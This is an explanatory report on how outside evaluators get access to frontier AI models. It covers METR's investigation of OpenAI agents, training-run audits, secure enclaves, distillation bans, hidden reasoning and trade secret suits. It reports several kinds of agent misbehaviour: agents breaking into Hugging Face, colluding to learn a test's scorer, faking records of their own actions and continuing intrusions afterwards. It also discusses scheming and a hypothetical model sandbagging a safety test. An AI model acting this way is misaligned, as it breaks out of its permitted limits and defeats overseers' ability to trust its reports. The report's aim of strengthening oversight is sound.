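Evaluators who work by agreement with a developer can get access that no account holder gets, such as to unreleased models, unedited reasoning and internal records. In exchange, they accept the developer's terms on what they may examine and publish. A detailed public example is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The researchers received more than a thousand transcripts, but their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how training had produced the behaviour. The public probably lost more from that exclusion than from OpenAI's redactions.

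### What developers ask evaluators to sign

Other invited evaluators include Apollo Research, the UK government's AI Security Institute and a testing centre in the US Commerce Department. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, developers typically grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can also influence the timing, scope and publication of the evaluators' work.

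In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. In October, Reuters reported that both companies had been bargaining privately for much tighter control over what evaluators publish. Stan (2026) summarises their replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports from new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it does not want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes secret details and lets evaluators disclose that it made large cuts.

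The right to approve a report is much broader than the right to remove secrets from it, because a company could use the approval right to block a finding that is merely embarrassing. The approval right also applies to the firms whose independence the public has had the least chance to judge. Looser terms seem possible. According to Stan, Reuters saw a contract that lets evaluators publish even confidential details without the company's consent and states that some developers already use it.

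Confidentiality clauses matter more than ownership of the report. An evaluator who writes a report would normally hold the copyright in its wording unless the contract assigns it to someone else, but a confidentiality clause can still stop her from publishing any of it.

Developers worry most about embedded evaluators, who work inside the company. Anthropic named its first, Accenture's AI arm Faculty, in September. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that a letter backed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton set out conditions for such arrangements. The companies fear that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. According to Reuters, two remedies under discussion are having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

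The second remedy would harm safety. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo argues that an outside evaluator is useful partly because it can combine what it learns at several companies about detecting deceptive models. An evaluator that works with only one company can't do that. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry jobs, which would reduce leaks without stopping an organisation from comparing developers.

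### METR at OpenAI

Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days in OpenAI's offices. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI set the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July 2026. The two sides agreed on seven questions, which covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what the agents did and why, and whether they collaborated or concealed their actions. At OpenAI's request, the researchers also asked whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour.

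That test was ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, many of which were impossible to complete as intended. The researchers found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had faked part of the record of its own actions.

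METR's access improved as the work went on. On the first two visits it had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. METR pointed out the gap this left in a draft report, and OpenAI invited the researchers back and gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had. OpenAI picked these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The first selection raised the same problem Judge Wang faced when OpenAI offered to hand over only the ChatGPT conversations that its own search had found.

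To estimate how much was still missing, METR randomly sampled 100 messages from the board and looked for the action that had sent each one. It concluded that its transcripts covered well over 95% of the relevant agents' activity on the board, or a bit over 90% after allowing for gaps within individual transcripts. Any evaluator who receives two overlapping sets of records could use this check. Unlike Wang, who could order OpenAI to produce the missing chats, METR could only ask for the missing transcripts.

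The agreement allowed METR to describe the general scope and terms of its work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI limited the public report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning. Developers guard this reasoning because rivals could train on it. METR's private report had contained more than a hundred excerpts, and METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed part of one agent's name, some figures about the transcripts, and some context about how it had trained and used the main model, which a reader would want when judging the risk. One of Reuters' sources similarly said that what developers consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk.

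METR stated on the first page of its report that, apart from the cuts it pointed out, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. Under California's SB 53, by contrast, only the developer vouches for its redactions. A statement like METR's is a useful protection that takes little effort, and it would be sensible to make it a standard term of evaluators' contracts.

The agreement also left several important questions unanswered.

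| Question | Why METR could not answer it |
|---|---|
| Would the main model behave this way again, or do something worse? | OpenAI had deactivated the model, and more harmful behaviour was out of scope |
| How did training produce the behaviour? | Out of scope |
| What did the agents do after 13 July, when they were still breaking into OpenAI's own systems? | Out of scope |
| Were OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes adequate? | Out of scope |
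| Were the transcripts complete and unedited? | METR could estimate what was missing, but relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had not redacted them |
| Did METR's own AI assistants mislead it? | The transcripts were too long for people to read, and the assistants ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents |

OpenAI redacted the draft and also commented on it, and METR made corrections and some changes to emphasis and tone. METR acknowledges that it knew it might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents, and that this affected its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but better confidentiality terms would not fix the problem, because an evaluator that depends on the next invitation has a reason to be gentle even when its contract lets it publish everything.

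### Looking inside a training run

The omitted question about training was important. In a report published the same day as METR's, OpenAI said that complex cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. MINT Research notes that Michael Chen, an adviser to the California office that receives incident reports, called for a "third-party deep dive" into these findings. METR had proposed that a full investigation should trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, work that The Decoder reports could take weeks or months.

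Apollo wants outsiders to examine training runs as a matter of routine. It worries about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer does not want. A model might scheme partway through training and then learn to hide it before anyone tests the finished version. Apollo proposes three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators test checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.
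2. They also examine the training data, the tasks and rewards, and records of the model's attempts.
3. They also review how the developer responded to each warning sign.

Apollo studied checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run without safety training, using a scenario about breaking promises. A late checkpoint sided with the grader over the developer's preferences 87% of the time, compared with 40% for an earlier one. This is good evidence that behaviour can change a great deal within a run. Testing only the finished model would miss scheming that appeared during training and then disappeared from view, but the study does not show this happening, because the worse behaviour came late.

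The third tier addresses a different concern, that a developer who keeps retraining a model to replace alarming reasoning with nicer-looking reasoning may only teach it to hide the problem. Each correction may be sensible, and a developer has little reason to look for the cumulative effect in its own work.

All three tiers would expose trade secrets, since even the first requires sharing raw reasoning in bulk. Apollo suggests that evaluators work on the developer's machines, with limits on how much data they can take out. It also suggests starting with an outdated training run, whose secrets would be worth less to a rival. MINT Research says that Anthropic already screens its training tasks internally but has acknowledged that the process "did not catch every problematic environment" in time.

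### How much access is appropriate?

Developers who sign the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving external evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. The Code says appropriate access may follow "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but does not explain what those terms mean for an evaluator. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, to fill this gap.

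| Level | What the evaluator can do with the model | Information about it | Standard in the EU Code | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | Also see some internals, such as word probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in capability |
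| AL3 | Also see all the internals and retrain the model | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

The researchers matched the access levels to the Code's standards based on their own reading. Under that reading, "best practice" awkwardly means the least access, so a developer could let evaluators do little more than an ordinary customer can and still describe its conduct as best practice.

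Charnock and colleagues consider leaks by evaluators unlikely but serious if they happen. One risk is that an evaluator unintentionally carries general know-how from one company to another. They recommend safeguards that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts, logs of every file an evaluator opens, and reading rooms on the company's premises. Evaluators could also run some tests on a model's internals through a controlled interface, without receiving the weights.

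These measures protect files and weights well but are less effective at protecting know-how, since a log can record that an evaluator opened a document, but not what she remembered from it. That is presumably why developers want to restrict where embedded evaluators work next.

*Frontier AI Auditing* grades how much confidence readers can place in an auditor's conclusions. At AI Assurance Level 1, which it describes as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Level 2, which the paper recommends as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and looks at the company as a whole as well as its models. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but neither Level 3 nor Level 4 is feasible yet.

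The paper accepts that many safety details should stay confidential, so it proposes that trusted people see them on the public's behalf. A few members of an audit team might read the most sensitive documents on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarize material too sensitive even for them. The public would get a redacted report, while the company's board, and in some cases a regulator, would get the full one. Sharing the full report this way would do more for safety than adding another level of access, because someone other than the company's managers could compare the two versions.

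### What deeper access added in experiments

Neither scheme measures how much each step improves an audit. Goyal and colleagues tried to measure this with their automated auditors. They started with the model's answer alone, then added its raw score or word probabilities, and then its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its calculation), working back from the answer towards the input. They ran each combination of access, queries and probe size 64 times.

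In the fairness task, which used 1,650 classifiers, a bigger probe reduced the typical error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because a gap between two groups is a property of the model's answers, so an auditor mainly needs enough answers to measure it.

The other two tasks use AUROC, the probability that the auditor rates a randomly chosen dishonest response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

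An auditor who saw only the model's answers scored about 0.5 at detecting whether a developer had swapped in the answer to a different input, however many queries the auditor made. Access to the model's raw score improved that result by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the answer improved it by another 0.06, and adding the layer nearest the input by another 0.05. An evaluator at AL1 might therefore be unable to catch this kind of cheating, though a chatbot's answers give an auditor much more information than a classifier's yes or no.

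In the lie detection task, these were the average scores for the four language models, with and without the hidden layer closest to the answer:

| What the auditor could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | about 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

One layer's output helped more than having thirty times as many transcripts, and each deeper layer added 0.01 or less. This is encouraging for contract negotiations, because a developer that refuses to share its weights might agree to share one layer's output, which reveals less and may be nearly as useful.

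That holds only for kinds of lie the auditor already knows. With full access and all the data, the probes averaged 0.99 on the kinds of lie they had been trained on and 0.67 on new kinds. On one new kind, in which a model under pressure picks an answer it wouldn't normally give, the probes for two of the models scored slightly below 0.5. More data often made performance on new kinds slightly worse, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of their training examples.

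### Testing a model without either side seeing the other's secrets

Evaluators also have reasons to keep their questions secret. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its training data and make later scores meaningless. Questions about weapons or hacking can also be dangerous in themselves. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, describe a mutual privacy problem, in which the evaluator and the model's owner each need something the other wants to hide. For example, the evaluator may want to run the model on her own computer, which requires the weights. The owner may want to watch what she does with the model, which would reveal her questions.

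In practice, one side usually compromises. Evaluators normally send their questions to the developer's servers, where the company can read them. Bucknall and colleagues note that OpenAI's o3 was evaluated only on a "semi-private" version of the ARC-AGI reasoning test, partly for this reason.

A secure enclave offers a way out. It is a sealed part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the computer's owner can't read what is inside. In a trial published on 27 August 2026, the auditing institute AVERI used one to test Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. MINT Research describes the procedure, which works roughly like this:

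1. Google and AVERI agree on the software that will run in the enclave. Each may black out parts of its code that contain trade secrets, but the hidden parts can use only pre-approved functions, none of which can send data over the network.
2. The hardware produces an attestation, a signed record of what software is running, so that each side can check that it matches what they approved.
3. Google sends in its encrypted weights, and AVERI sends in encrypted questions from a reserve set that nobody had used before.
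4. The model answers the questions inside the enclave.
5. AVERI alone decrypts the answers and grades them.

Google doesn't see the questions and AVERI doesn't see the weights, but both can trust that the approved software produced the answers. Attestation could also address the answer swapping in Goyal and colleagues' experiment without showing the auditor the model's internals.

The trial fell short of this design in two ways. It still included some Google code that AVERI could not inspect or restrict, which AVERI knew and accepted. Google's services also signed and checked the attestation, and nobody outside the company could fully reproduce the enclave's operating system from its source code. AVERI therefore still had to trust Google to some extent, which may be acceptable in a voluntary trial but is a poor basis for an audit meant to rule out deception by the developer.

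The computing overhead was small, estimated at less than 5%. Lawyers and engineers account for most of the expense, because the parties have to negotiate agreements and review each other's code. Charnock and colleagues add that everyone involved has to be online at the same time. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite is also small enough to fit on one chip, and the next step is to build enclaves that span many chips. Progress has been fairly quick, though. A 2024 demonstration with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used GPT-2, by then five years old, and five sample questions.

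An enclave also can't show that the model inside is the one customers will use. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a developer could submit a safer version for testing and release a more commercially attractive one. They suggest giving each version a unique identifier that reveals nothing else about it. An evaluator would still need a way to check the identifier after release.

An enclave can remove the trade secret objection to running a test, but evaluators still have to negotiate the right to disclose their findings. AVERI gave its results to Google in a confidential report, and the public learned how the test worked but not how Gemini scored.

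### What governments can demand

Government evaluators don't necessarily get better terms. Charnock and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute, like Apollo, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The longest category of evaluation they describe lasts more than 20 working days.

The US centre began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and now has "Super Intelligence" in its name. Tech Policy Press says it works through voluntary agreements with developers. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

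The terms of federal review are also secret. According to The Next Web, a planned 90-day mandatory review of new models became a voluntary 30-day one. Semafor reported that the administration then told a handful of companies it would not publish the framework for these reviews. In September 2026, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked the White House to release it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). There may be good reasons to keep particular tests secret, but they don't apply to the rules about who sets a review's scope and who sees the results. Unless those rules are public, outsiders can't tell what passing a federal review means.

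The EU's AI Office is in a stronger position because it can demand answers from developers. Some of its August 2026 requests for information covered external evaluation. The replies are confidential, so the public won't learn from them how much access evaluators get. But the Office can compare the replies, and it could use them to publish a minimum for what counts as "appropriate" access. Evaluators could cite that minimum when negotiating contracts, so it would help them more than the replies would.

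Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. From January 2028, frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries. Developers will presumably still choose their auditors. According to MINT Research, Miles Brundage, who runs AVERI, has raised the possibility of a rule that companies "can pay but not select". Such a rule would largely remove the pressure that METR described, because an auditor's next job would no longer depend on whether the last company liked its report.

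## Bans on distillation and the hiding of model reasoning

OpenAI let METR publish only thirty excerpts of its agents' reasoning, because rivals could train their own models on such material. Developers try to prevent this copying, called distillation, by forbidding it in their terms of service and by showing customers only a summary of the model's reasoning. The terms have done little to stop Chinese developers and might not hold up in court. Hiding the reasoning is probably more effective, but it can deprive outside evaluators of some of the best evidence that a model is deceiving them.

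### How distillation works

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model (the teacher). AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University did it in 2024:

1. They selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model.
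2. They translated the answers with a cheaper OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini.
3. They assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages.
4. They used these to train Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, further.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because it gets repeated use out of one expensive query. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and the developer of the student model still needs advanced chips.

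A company that distils its own model can train the student to match the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token. Outsiders usually see only the token the teacher chose, which carries much less information. Access to the teacher's reasoning can make up for some of this loss, since a worked solution gives the student more to imitate than a bare answer. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes reasoning as one of the most expensive abilities to develop, which makes reasoning traces especially valuable to a rival.

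### Why developers rely on contracts

A model's answers have no US copyright without a human author. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, Henderson and Lemley (2025) think the user is more likely to qualify as the author than the developer is. OpenAI and Anthropic also assign any rights they have in the outputs to their users. A developer could argue that its weights contain text its own staff wrote, but this argument would also help authors who claim the weights contain their books.

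Developers therefore depend mainly on contracts, and their bans differ in scope.

| Terms | What they forbid |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, consumers | Using outputs to develop models that compete with OpenAI; extracting outputs automatically |
| OpenAI, businesses | Using outputs to develop competing AI models, with some exceptions |
| Anthropic, businesses | Using its services to build a competing product or service, including to train competing models |
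| Google, Gemini API (February 2025) | Developing models that compete with its services; extracting or replicating the underlying models |

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* restrict what customers do with outputs, whereas Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* restrict the purposes for which customers use Claude. Anthropic's terms cover competing products as well as competing models. Read literally, they could stop a start-up from using Claude to build a rival coding assistant, even if the start-up never trained a model.

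OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) made an exception to the ban on distillation that let customers train classifiers on outputs, provided they did not distribute the classifiers. A safety researcher could therefore train a tool to detect deceptive answers, but could not safely publish it unless she was sure it didn't compete with OpenAI's products.

Developers of open-weight models have taken very different approaches.

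| Model | May others train new models on its outputs? |
|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 2 (2023) | No, unless the new model is itself based on Llama 2 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 (2024) | Yes, but the new model's name must begin with "Llama" |
| Stability AI, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) | Not to create or improve other foundational generative models |
| Cohere, Aya Expanse | Not for commercial purposes |
| Google, Gemma (2024) | Google claims no rights in the outputs, though its licence has other conditions |
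| DeepSeek, R1 (2025) | Yes, the licence expressly permits distillation |

These licences are even harder to enforce than a chatbot's terms of service. An open-source licence normally works because anyone who breaks it loses permission to use a copyrighted work, but copyright probably doesn't protect model weights. People also re-upload models without the original conditions, so a later user may never have agreed to them.

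### From DeepSeek R1 to the September advisory

DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025. According to Just Security, Microsoft's security researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API in 2024. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

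In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its models in violation of its terms of service, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports. According to Computer Weekly, Anthropic said the three companies had generated more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an average of about 670 exchanges per account, fewer than many honest researchers need to measure how often a safeguard fails.

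The US government took up the complaint on 23 April 2026 in a memo by Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser. He accused entities based mainly in China of using tens of thousands of proxy accounts and using jailbreaks "to expose proprietary information", as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. China's embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

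On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the agencies also listed the American models each company had targeted and explained how it had disguised its requests. According to CyberInsider, the agencies described distillation as central to how these companies develop models and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the practice.

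American and Chinese officials had discussed the matter privately in Chengdu in July. The Americans warned that some of the activity could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese officials replied that distillation is a standard technique and that they were open to acting against real theft, but they made no concrete commitments. Both sides had a point, since distillation is common and legal in itself, but creating thousands of accounts under false names is not standard research practice.

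Accounts differ on how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. A US official told Reuters that the US government considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

The public evidence shows that distillation happened but not how much it contributed to the resulting models. The Jamestown Foundation cites a Chinese study in which Alibaba's Qwen-Max identified itself as Claude and DeepSeek-V3 answered that OpenAI had created it. This is suggestive, but the web is full of text from ChatGPT and Claude, so a model could pick up such answers without deliberate distillation. Measuring the effect would require training the same model with and without the disputed outputs, which only the companies could do. The EU's training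 summaries should at least name the model whose outputs were used, though.

### Could OpenAI enforce its ban?

To make a Chinese developer pay for training a model on ChatGPT's answers, OpenAI would first have to show that the developer had agreed to its terms of use. US courts usually hold people to terms they had to accept to open an account. But a contract doesn't bind third parties, so OpenAI might have no claim against a developer that bought the answers from a data supplier or found them in a public dataset.

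OpenAI would also need somewhere to bring the claim. Its consumer terms apply California law and require arbitration of disputes, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Terms of Use*. China has joined the main treaty on enforcing foreign arbitration awards, so an award might be easier to enforce there than a US judgment, though a Chinese court could still refuse to enforce it.

Damages would be difficult to prove. OpenAI claims no ownership of the answers, and it may have been paid for every query. It could seek the profits it lost to the rival model, but it would have to separate the effect of its answers from the effect of the rival's own engineering, and Reuters' sources disagree on that question. As of 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction to enforce its terms of use.

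Federal copyright law could defeat the claim altogether. It overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that amount to copyright under another name. US courts disagree about when a contract claim does so:

- In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court in Chicago enforced a ban on commercial use of a database. It reasoned that a contract restricts only the people who agree to it, whereas copyright restricts everyone. Many other courts have followed it.
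- In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the appeals court in New York rejected a claim by a website that publishes song lyrics. Genius didn't own the lyrics, but it had sued Google for breaching its terms by copying its transcriptions. The court held that this was really a claim about copying, which belongs to copyright law.
- In *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024), Judge Alsup, who later ruled on Anthropic's books, rejected X's contract claim against a company that had collected public posts and sold them. He objected that X was creating a "private copyright system" through terms it imposed on hundreds of millions of people.

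Henderson and Lemley think Alsup's reasoning fits bans on distillation almost perfectly. A developer that enforced such a ban would control text it doesn't own, and would deny its rivals the fair use argument it relies on when it trains on other people's books. Developers also have a practical reason not to sue. A ruling that website terms can prevent AI training would help OpenAI against DeepSeek, but it would also help every website whose terms OpenAI may have broken.

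The same reasoning applies less strongly to terms that forbid harmful uses, such as fraud or malicious code, because those terms protect the public rather than control copying. So courts are more likely to uphold a developer's safety rules than its ban on competition.

Other laws are of limited help to OpenAI. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people with permission to use a computer system do not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. OpenAI would have a better argument against someone it had banned who then opened new accounts under false names, because that person arguably had no permission.

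### Why trade secret law rewards hiding the reasoning

A trade secret claim looks more promising than a copyright claim because it doesn't require a human author. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* describes a theory in which the secret is everything the model learned at a cost of billions of dollars, which the owner offers only through controlled access. The distiller's defence would be that it lawfully worked out how a product behaves by studying it. A lawsuit filed in February 2025 alleged that extracting data from a generative AI system was misappropriation, according to the Rutgers Institute for Information Policy & Law.

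Fake accounts would strengthen a trade secret claim, because federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to acquire a secret. The developer would still have to show that it had kept the information secret, which is difficult for answers it sells to millions of people but much easier for reasoning that customers aren't supposed to see. A developer that displayed its models' full reasoning to everyone would probably fail to show this, so trade secret law adds to the commercial incentive to hide the reasoning.

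### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show

When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it announced that users would see a model-written summary of o1's reasoning instead of the original. It cited user experience, competitive advantage, and the option of monitoring the reasoning. Henderson and Lemley note that OpenAI also began threatening to ban users who tried to trick the model into revealing the hidden text.

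Monitoring is a serious reason to hide a model's reasoning. OpenAI wanted the model to reason freely, without being trained to make its thoughts polite or compliant, so that the company could look for signs of manipulation. If customers could see all of this reasoning, the company would be under pressure to train the model not to produce anything embarrassing, and a model trained that way might learn to hide its intentions.

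The other two developers also restricted access to their models' reasoning in 2025. Anthropic displayed the full reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, but with Claude 4 in May it began summarising longer reasoning and offered full access only to customers who arranged it. Google replaced Gemini's full reasoning with summaries that same month. DeepSeek, which was accused of copying American models, let anyone read R1's full reasoning, so outsiders could examine it more closely than the reasoning of those models.

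Outside evaluators can negotiate for more access than customers get, as METR did with OpenAI, though they rarely obtain the original reasoning. Independent researchers with ordinary accounts have nobody to negotiate with. If they try to make the model reveal its reasoning, the company may mistake them for people distilling the model, who use the same jailbreaks.

### What a summary leaves out

Suppose an evaluator asks a model how to make a virus more contagious, and the model gives a wrong answer. In its original reasoning, the model finds the right answer, suspects that it is taking a safety test, and decides to give a wrong answer. The summary of that reasoning reads, "The model compared several methods and chose the most plausible." An evaluator who saw only the summary would probably conclude that the model lacked a dangerous ability, when it had hidden one.

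Even a summariser that works as intended may drop a sentence about being tested, because its job is to explain briefly to customers how the model reached its answer, and the sentence may look irrelevant. Developers may also instruct it to leave out details that would help a distiller. Without the original reasoning, the evaluator can't tell what is missing or measure how often the summaries omit something important.

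In 2025, OpenAI researchers found that an automated monitor with access to a model's reasoning caught far more cheating on coding tasks than one that saw only the model's actions. This supports OpenAI's case for leaving the reasoning untouched, but it also shows how much outsiders lose by not seeing it. The full text is imperfect evidence, since models can work some things out without writing them down, but an evaluator who has it can compare it with what the model did.

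### Do the bans make AI safer?

The safety argument for restricting distillation is that distillation spreads dangerous abilities without the original model's safeguards. A distiller who collects a teacher model's answers about mathematics and programming does not need to collect its refusals. Kratsios also claimed in his memo that distillation can strip away a model's safeguards, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CNAS (2026), a US think tank, adds that once AI systems speed up their own development, progress gained through distillation could strengthen China's national security apparatus.

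Slower copying would also give developers and governments more time to prepare for each new ability. But much of this benefit depends on companies detecting and blocking suspicious accounts, which they can do whether or not a court would enforce their terms. The terms alone have had little effect on Chinese developers. Researchers at Alibaba and Shanghai Jiao Tong University described training on OpenAI's outputs in their papers, evidently without much fear of a lawsuit.

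A model can also lack safeguards for reasons other than distillation. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which removing 3% of an open model's weights disabled its safeguards. Someone could do this to an American open-weight model without any distillation.

The bans are more likely to influence organizations that can't ignore a US contract, such as start-ups with investors and universities with cautious lawyers. Training on a model's outputs is an ordinary research method. Stanford researchers, for example, used ChatGPT's answers and Meta's open weights to build Alpaca, a small model that imitated ChatGPT and was much cheaper to run. It is unclear how much research the bans have prevented, because nobody has counted the projects that lawyers stopped. The deterrent can't be very strong, though, since many people have published datasets of GPT-4's answers despite OpenAI's terms.

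The competitive disadvantage is clearer for start-ups. A start-up that obeys the bans must either pay people to write training examples or use a weaker teacher model with a looser licence.

Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislators to ban harmful uses of AI directly instead of leaving companies to write the rules. In *The Terms and Conditions of Generative AI*, Newman and Sawicki (2026) propose voiding problematic terms and penalising companies that fill their contracts with unenforceable ones. These changes would deter honest researchers less, but they would also make developers rely even more on hiding their models' reasoning.

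Developers could protect their models' reasoning from rivals and still show it to evaluators. A distiller has to take away large amounts of the text to train a model on it, but an evaluator can do much of the work on the developer's premises, as METR did.

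## Trade secret suits, secrecy agreements and employees who report risks

A rival can learn from a developer by copying its model's answers or by hiring the people who built the model. Those people also know about safety problems that the company may never have shown an outside evaluator. Developers use trade secret suits and confidentiality agreements to control what employees take to a competitor, but both can also discourage employees from warning outsiders about safety problems. US law gives reasonable protection to an employee who reports a violation to a regulator, much less to one who reports a danger that breaks no law, and very little to one who goes to a journalist.

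### xAI v. OpenAI

In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI for OpenAI. xAI alleged that one engineer, Xuechen Li, had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, had copied code and internal documents to his own device. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a lawyer's running account of the dispute, reports that the trade secrets xAI claimed include training methods, data centre designs, supplier prices and "proprietary safety tuning protocols". xAI was therefore willing to sue to keep part of its safety work secret.

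xAI sued Li in August 2025 and won a temporary order that kept him out of any job at OpenAI until xAI confirmed that he no longer had its files. OpenAI withdrew its offer. The day before xAI sued, the FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room, and he has since learned that he is the subject of a criminal investigation.

In September xAI sued OpenAI too. *XAI V. OpenAI* (Tishler, 2026) points out that xAI's success against Li weakened this case. Li never started at OpenAI, so xAI could hardly argue that OpenAI had used what he took. xAI emphasized a "cloud storage" link that an OpenAI recruiter had sent him, but OpenAI's *Motion to Dismiss, or in the Alternative, to Strike* (2025) describes the link as a portal for paperwork about pay and benefits. By xAI's own account, Fraiture had deleted the code before he joined OpenAI.

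Judge Rita Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI had described what its employees did before they joined OpenAI, not what OpenAI did. She let xAI amend its complaint, and the new version added that OpenAI had encouraged a new hire to talk about his work at xAI. On 15 June she dismissed that complaint too, without allowing another amendment. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026), she regarded asking about past work as a routine part of hiring and feared that a ruling for xAI could make employers liable "any time they inquire about a candidate's past work". She also found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation under federal law.

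xAI gave notice of an appeal to the Ninth Circuit on 13 July. Hours later OpenAI asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal costs. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI* notes that OpenAI would have to show that xAI sued in bad faith, which is much harder than showing that it lost.

Even if xAI wins its appeal, it will have to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. This is harder to prove for training code than for a customer list, where the theft becomes apparent once the company starts calling the customers. A chatbot's answers don't show whether stolen code was used to train it, and rivals' models improve so fast anyway that a sudden jump in ability is weak evidence.

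### Two suits that went further

WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, overcame this problem in 2019 after accusing its former chief executive and former head of hardware of copying source code for a new competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after one of them left, AllRide demonstrated driving abilities that WeRide's expert considered impossible to develop independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar in the same unusual place as WeRide, a position that WeRide's code required. Judge Edward Davila granted a preliminary injunction, and in 2020 he entered default against AllRide for destroying evidence.

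Davila is now hearing the suit Apple filed against OpenAI on 10 July 2026. Apple alleges that its former employees took hardware secrets to help OpenAI build consumer devices, and that OpenAI's chief hardware officer asked Apple staff to bring prototypes to their job interviews. By August Apple suspected at least 11 more people, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets.

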